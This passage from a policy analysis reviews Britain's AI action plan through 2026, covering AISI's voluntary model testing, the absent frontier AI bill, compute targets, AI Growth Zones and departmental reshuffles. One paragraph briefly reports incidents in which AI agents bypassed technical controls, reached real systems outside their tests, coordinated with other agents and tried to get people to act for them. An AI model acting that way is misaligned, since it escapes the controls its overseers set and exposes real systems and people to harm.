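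All of this gives AISI more technical capacity than it had in January 2025, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, told reporters that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). AISI's own measurements support her concern.

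### The missing bill

Kyle could change AISI's name and remit by announcing it at a conference because no Act of Parliament defined either. A future minister could close AISI almost as easily. Statutory status would make that harder, but would not by itself give AISI power over companies. Parliament would have to grant that power through something like the frontier AI bill, for instance by requiring developers to submit new models for testing.

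The bill was first delayed in 2025. That June, the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a more comprehensive law that would also cover copyright, and that he would leave it until the next session of Parliament. By October, ministers were talking mainly about what AISI did without a law. When a member of Parliament asked about compulsory testing before release, Narayan replied that AISI tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers. In *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) answered a peer's question about binding regulatory functions for AISI by stressing its commitment to scientific research.

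Narayan usually argued that existing regulators already control AI at the point of use, for example when a bank or a hospital deploys it. He repeated this in the Commons on 20 May 2026 and mentioned new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that AISI's work before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. AISI has no power to block a release, and it may not have seen Grok's model beforehand. When Narayan told Parliament on 8 July which companies gave AISI access to their main models before release, he named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI but not xAI, as eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported. He also said that legislation could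 eventually form part of the government's approach.

Access from those three is not guaranteed either. After Burnham took office, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report is right, a company that had cooperated with AISI since the beginning could refuse access, and Britain had no legal means to require it.

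The events of the summer increased the pressure. Narayan's September statement addressed cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents had bypassed technical controls, reached real systems outside their tests, and sometimes coordinated with other agents or tried to get people to act for them. In her House of Commons letter three days earlier, Onwurah had asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting rules applied to such incidents.

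Narayan announced no frontier AI bill in reply. He told Parliament that existing best practice in security and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He meant this as reassurance, and it does suggest that the problem was still controllable. But it is also a fairly good argument for legislation. If developers knew how to prevent the incidents and didn't, the obvious remedy is to require them to. Narayan offered to consider clarifying or strengthening protections for autonomous systems through cyber-security codes and guidance. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

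He was blunter at Labour's autumn conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The courts have not settled the question, since Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI after accepting that it had no evidence of training in Britain.

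Even if Narayan were right about the law, this would be an odd argument from a government that had adopted Clifford's plan. He was relying on a lack of data centres, but ministers were trying to build them, and Clifford had asked ministers to loosen the copyright rules for AI training. The argument also offers Britain no protection from models built abroad, where nearly all frontier models come from.

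Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but he put equal weight on expertise. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed inspectors to enforce them. The comparison is a fair defence of investing in AISI first, but it also weakens his case, because the factory inspectors had legal powers to enter mills and AISI's staff need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, reported that the government was exploring more robust legal protections. Narayan also told developers, according to the same report, not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no power to compel them.

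The government said it would legislate if there was evidence of serious gaps. This is sensible, but ministers did not say how serious a gap had to be. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie argued that AI had already met any reasonable test. Labour's manifesto pledge had rested largely on hypothetical capabilities in 2024, the blogger wrote, but systems like Mythos had since made them real. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence in Britain, arguing that AISI's research and voluntary testing could not protect the country from it.

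The limited reach of British law is a better argument for ministers than the ones Narayan used at the conference. In the Lords exchange of 16 June, a peer said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not American from Mythos and another model, Fable. No British statute could have reversed that. But a law could set conditions for selling frontier models in Britain, or require companies to report incidents to the government.

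Sunak's government had not legislated either. In February 2024 it wrote that every country would eventually need AI laws once people understood the risks better, a position close to Narayan's in 2026. AISI had no power to compel developers under the Conservatives and still has none. Safety therefore lost ground on legal power only compared with what Labour had promised, although the lack of that power is worse now than in 2024 because the models are much more capable.

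Blaming Clifford for this would be unfair, since he had asked for quick clarity on the rules. The wish to attract AI companies may well have made ministers more hesitant, but in public they cited the existing regulators, the need for evidence and the limits of acting alone.

By the end of November Burnham was putting most of his effort into the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement he wanted the G20 countries to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under it, people would keep control of AI, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check their work. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supported using the presidency in this way but cautioned that Britain needed American and Chinese support. In the meantime Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing.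 At home he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services, data centres and IT providers to defend themselves and report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill covers organisations that might suffer an AI-assisted attack and leaves the testing of frontier models voluntary.

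## What had been delivered by the end of 2026

On 29 January 2026 the UK government published a review of the plan's first year and said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. It also opened a public dashboard to track each action. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the result a solid C or perhaps a B minus.

Officials measured progress against the government's response, which often promised less than Clifford wanted. The government could keep some of those promises by publishing a document or exploring an idea. For example, Recommendation 1 called for a ten-year investment commitment, but the government promised a ten-year roadmap. It published the *UK Compute Roadmap* in 2025, with up to £2 billion for public computing. techUK, the trade body for technology companies, listed compute planning in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) among the areas where the dashboard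 showed most progress. A minister could fairly say the government had kept its promise, but "up to £2 billion" is a maximum, not a ten-year commitment, and the roadmap's main target falls in 2030.

According to techUK, the unfinished quarter of the plan's actions included many of those closest to everyday use, such as expanding pilots nationwide, helping small firms adopt AI and resolving regulatory uncertainty.

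AI was helping to read a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans. But the money came from the NHS diagnostic fund that Clifford had cited as a model, so that work had begun before he wrote the plan. Minute, a tool that takes notes at meetings, had reached 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. The government and its industry partners had also delivered a million AI courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers, although one worker can take several courses.

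### Regulation and copyright

Progress on regulation was slower. Lewis Silkin found that the government had met only half of the recommendations in that area. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) lists the steps ministers could cite, mainly funding for assurance and for regulators' AI skills, and a consultation on an "AI Growth Lab".

The Growth Lab would supervise trials of AI products that existing rules hold back, in any sector. It resembles the central licensing body that Clifford had suggested and the government had left out of its response. By January 2026 ministers had only issued a call for evidence, so it was too early to tell whether the lab could override a specialist regulator.

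The government had made no progress on the copyright reform Clifford wanted. In its December 2024 consultation, it had favoured letting developers train AI on published work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the idea throughout 2025. Peers led by the film director Beeban Kidron repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose what they had copied, but the government got the bill through without that duty. A year after the plan, the dashboard still showed work on reforming text and data mining as not started, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The law seems to have stayed the same after that, since Narayan was still citing it in the autumn as an obstacle to training a frontier model in Britain.

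The creative industries had therefore blocked the change they feared, but had not secured disclosure. The EU rules that Clifford had used as a benchmark were also changing. In January 2026 a European Parliament committee backed full transparency and fair payment for copyrighted work used in AI.

Recommendation 13, which the government had only partly accepted, got further. Twelve cultural institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, were piloting a marketplace for licensing their digitised collections. Licensing is easier to agree on because the owners choose what to offer.

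### Compute

The UK government put the country's AI computing capacity at 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). Nearly all of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025. Sunak's government had ordered it in 2023, so the plan accounts for little of the tenfold rise.

The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, twenty times the starting point of 21. Ministers chose a more demanding starting point than the 2 exaFLOPs of 2024, from which a twentyfold increase would have required only 40. The target is still far short of the thousandfold growth that Clifford's own assumptions imply.

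The first stage of the AI Research Resource, made up of Isambard-AI and the smaller Dawn machine in Cambridge, cost about £250 million (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). The table combines that cost with Clifford's fourfold growth and eightfold gain in computing per pound, and his further assumption that the same computing would need a quarter of the power by 2030.

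| | The government's target | Keeping pace with fourfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in capacity, 2025 to 2030 | 20 times | 1,024 times |
| Capacity in 2030 | 420 exaFLOPs | about 21,500 exaFLOPs |
| Cost at 2030 prices | 2.5 times the first stage, about £625 million | 128 times the first stage, about £32 billion |
| Electricity | 5 times | 256 times |

The roadmap's budget of more than £1 billion for the expansion looks about right for the target, since officials cannot wait until 2030 to buy everything. But in 2030 they would have about 2% of the capacity needed to keep pace, and no British government was going to spend £32 billion to close that gap.

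Fourfold growth is probably the wrong standard for this resource, though, because it describes the race to build frontier models, which most British researchers are not in. Salmon describes a study for the business department in which the consultancy Technopolis expected British demand for AI computing to rise from 33–40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, roughly a thirtyfold increase, or a doubling every year. A twentyfold expansion would fall somewhat short of that demand. The target is therefore reasonable for university science and small companies, but of little use for training a model to rival OpenAI's.

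Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. This cannot be a share of the same 33 billion chip-hours, because Isambard-AI's roughly 5,400 chips could supply less than 0.2% of them even running nonstop. The study's survey probably over-represented existing users of national machines.

Those people were mostly pleased. Another consultancy, London Economics, found that officials had set up the two supercomputers remarkably quickly and that 43 universities had run 414 projects on them. About two-fifths of users reported an innovation, product or service as a result. London Economics also estimated that public AI computing would return £6 for every £1 spent, but that figure covers the whole investment, most of which is still to come. The machines had enough capacity during the period it studied, but demand was starting to approach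 the limit as the government gave startups time on them. As other countries kept building, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

### Investment pledges and the AI Growth Zones

By January 2026 the UK government counted £68 billion of investment "pledged" since the plan came out. In the review it credited the AI Growth Zones with "generating" £28.2 billion and more than 15,000 jobs, wording that sounds more like money already spent. It had designated five zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire in Scotland. But in the same review it listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

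The North East zone shows how loose such figures can be. Ministers said in September 2025 that it could attract up to £20 billion. In response to a freedom of information request, DSIT explained that this was its estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, so no company had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) adds that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the designation and that developers planned no others. EuropeanPowell is a critic of such zones and advised the campaigners who made the request, but the explanation of the £20 billion came from DSIT itself. The review gives no breakdown of the £28.2 billion, so it is unclear whether that total includes any of the North East estimate.

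Construction was well behind the pledges. In January 2026, ground preparation had begun at only one of the four zones that existed at the time, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). Developers often faced waits of eight to ten years for a grid connection, especially around London and the South East, so faster planning approval did little for data centres that could not get power.

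Culham, the first zone, was supposed to lead the way, but Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (30 November 2026) described it as still one of three proposed data centres in the county.

The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced new money and a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell. A month earlier, Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) had reported a Guardian investigation's finding that a Scottish developer misrepresented its plans to bring in a nuclear reactor's worth of power. The developer's scheme is apparently the one at the centre of the Lanarkshire zone, in which case the £300 million is less than 4% of the advertised £8.2 billion. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) describes a similar power shortage at another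 flagship project.

Residents had little say in any of this. *Zoned Out* (2026), by the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption, examined whom ministers and senior officials had met about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of the ministers' meetings. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after deciding to designate the groups' areas. The government held no national consultation, whereas Germany, Canada and Ireland held one on their data centre strategies. The charity called for a pause on new zones.

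Ministers refused to slow the building of data centres, which the growth minister regarded as essential infrastructure (Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, 2026). They did consider making developers invest in the places where they build (Collins, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, 2026). In November, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into electricity costs, grid connections and access to computing (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026). The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, does not seem to have examined the plan as a whole.

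### The Sovereign AI Unit

The government did more on recommendation 50 than it had promised. Its response had not mentioned direct investment, but by January 2026 it had given the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to invest in British companies. James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton became the unit's chair.

In its first year the unit mostly supported research. It allocated time on public supercomputers to projects such as MACE, a Cambridge model that simulates materials, and put £8 million into OpenBind, a dataset meant to help AI discover drugs. It also helped expand a fellowship for AI talent run by ARIA and the investor Pillar VC. The next phase, funded by the new money, was due to begin in April 2026. In November the unit and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a company in Bristol and London that designs AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's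 *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

This is a sensible investment for a medium-sized country, because a good chip company can succeed without outspending the American labs. But it gives Britain much less of the influence over frontier AI that Clifford wanted in exchange for state help, because owning part of a chip designer brings no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains and releases its models.

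### Whether the economy has grown because of it

The figures that the government published with its review are counts of courses, scans, zones and pledges, and none of them measures productivity or economic growth. The closest figure to an economic result is the investment raised by British AI companies, which rose from £2.6 billion in 2023 to £3.3 billion in 2024 and £6 billion in 2025. This investment grew much faster in the plan's first year, but investors were investing heavily in AI in many countries at the time.

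City AM concluded that the plan had succeeded if judged only by the amount invested. It also reported that only £456.5 million of the £20.2 billion raised by leading British AI companies had come from the government, which makes it hard to credit ministers with the total.

No official statistic appears to show that the plan has affected productivity. An effect could hardly be expected in less than two years, and statisticians would struggle to separate it from the effect of AI that businesses would have adopted anyway. Adoption is a better early sign, and the government's own research on it was not encouraging. According to techUK's summary of that research, businesses were adopting AI cautiously and unevenly, mostly in narrow, off-the-shelf uses.

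Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, thought the government was measuring the wrong things. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li (2026) wrote that "activity is not achievement", referring to a dashboard that records money allocated and programmes launched. He argued that British companies hold back from AI because unclear liability, weak assurance and fragmented data make the risks look too high for the reward, and that training more people will not change this. He also expected companies that reorganise late to stay behind permanently, because the gains from AI compound.

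Li offered little data for that last claim, and companies that wait can buy better and cheaper systems than the early adopters had. His point about incentives is stronger. It would explain why adoption was cautious despite a million courses, and it would make the slow progress on regulation more harmful than it appears on a dashboard that counts every action equally.

MPs found a similar problem in the public sector. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the government in *Rewiring the state* (2026) for having no clear plan for its "truly digital state" and no overarching measures of success. The committee thought optimistic claims, such as savings of £45 billion a year from digitisation, had damaged the government's credibility and demoralised civil servants. It also worried about how dependent the state had become on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft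 and Palantir.

### The plan under Burnham

In July 2026, Burnham broke up DSIT, the department responsible for the plan. Ministers argued that technology belonged in every part of government rather than in a department of its own.

He put a new AI Taskforce at the centre. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it directs the government's AI strategy and is meant to work like the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan leads it as AI minister, and it reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant.

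According to Tom Loosemore, a founder of the Government Digital Service, the culture department would take the government's AI incubator, which builds tools for public services, and the business department would oversee AI adoption and emerging technologies (cited in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Ball doubted that Narayan would control much of this from day to day, and feared that Burnham had spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp it. One consultant who works with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October. But DSIT's critics had also complained of low morale and slow progress, so the new arrangement should not be compared with a department that worked well.

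The government continued to announce AI funding. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, with £750 million of it for a national AI supercomputer and British chips. This is probably the same money as in Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026), which dates from 8 June, six weeks before Burnham took office, although the plan is often associated with him. In August the government opened a competition for startups with ideas for improving public services, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).

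The October package put well over half of its money into security, almost the opposite balance to Clifford's plan. Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026) put the total at more than £600 million, and by Budget day on 28 October it had passed £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes and £120 million for AISI, which together make £415 million for security. The Sovereign AI Unit's fund received £60 million.

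Most of his programmes nevertheless continued. The table shows which department had charge of each, judging partly by who was making the announcements.

| Part of the plan | Who had charge of it in late 2026 | Recent activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Research Resource | Business department | Published evaluations and a forecast of demand |
| AI Growth Zones | Cabinet Office | Announced £300 million for Lanarkshire |
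| AI in public services | Cabinet Office, with the incubator in the culture department | Launched the £100 million competition with the Treasury |
| AI champions for industries | Cabinet Office | Updated their adoption plans in November |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Cabinet Office | Invested in Fractile |
| AISI | Cabinet Office | Received £120 million |

Responsibility for AI was not clearly divided between departments. Loosemore had understood that the business department would look after AI adoption, but the Cabinet Office published the *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). Narayan answers to Parliament for AI more often than any other minister, but the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, is responsible for the supercomputers, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, is responsible for the incubator. None of them appears to have updated the count of 38 out of 50 actions that DSIT announced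 in January.
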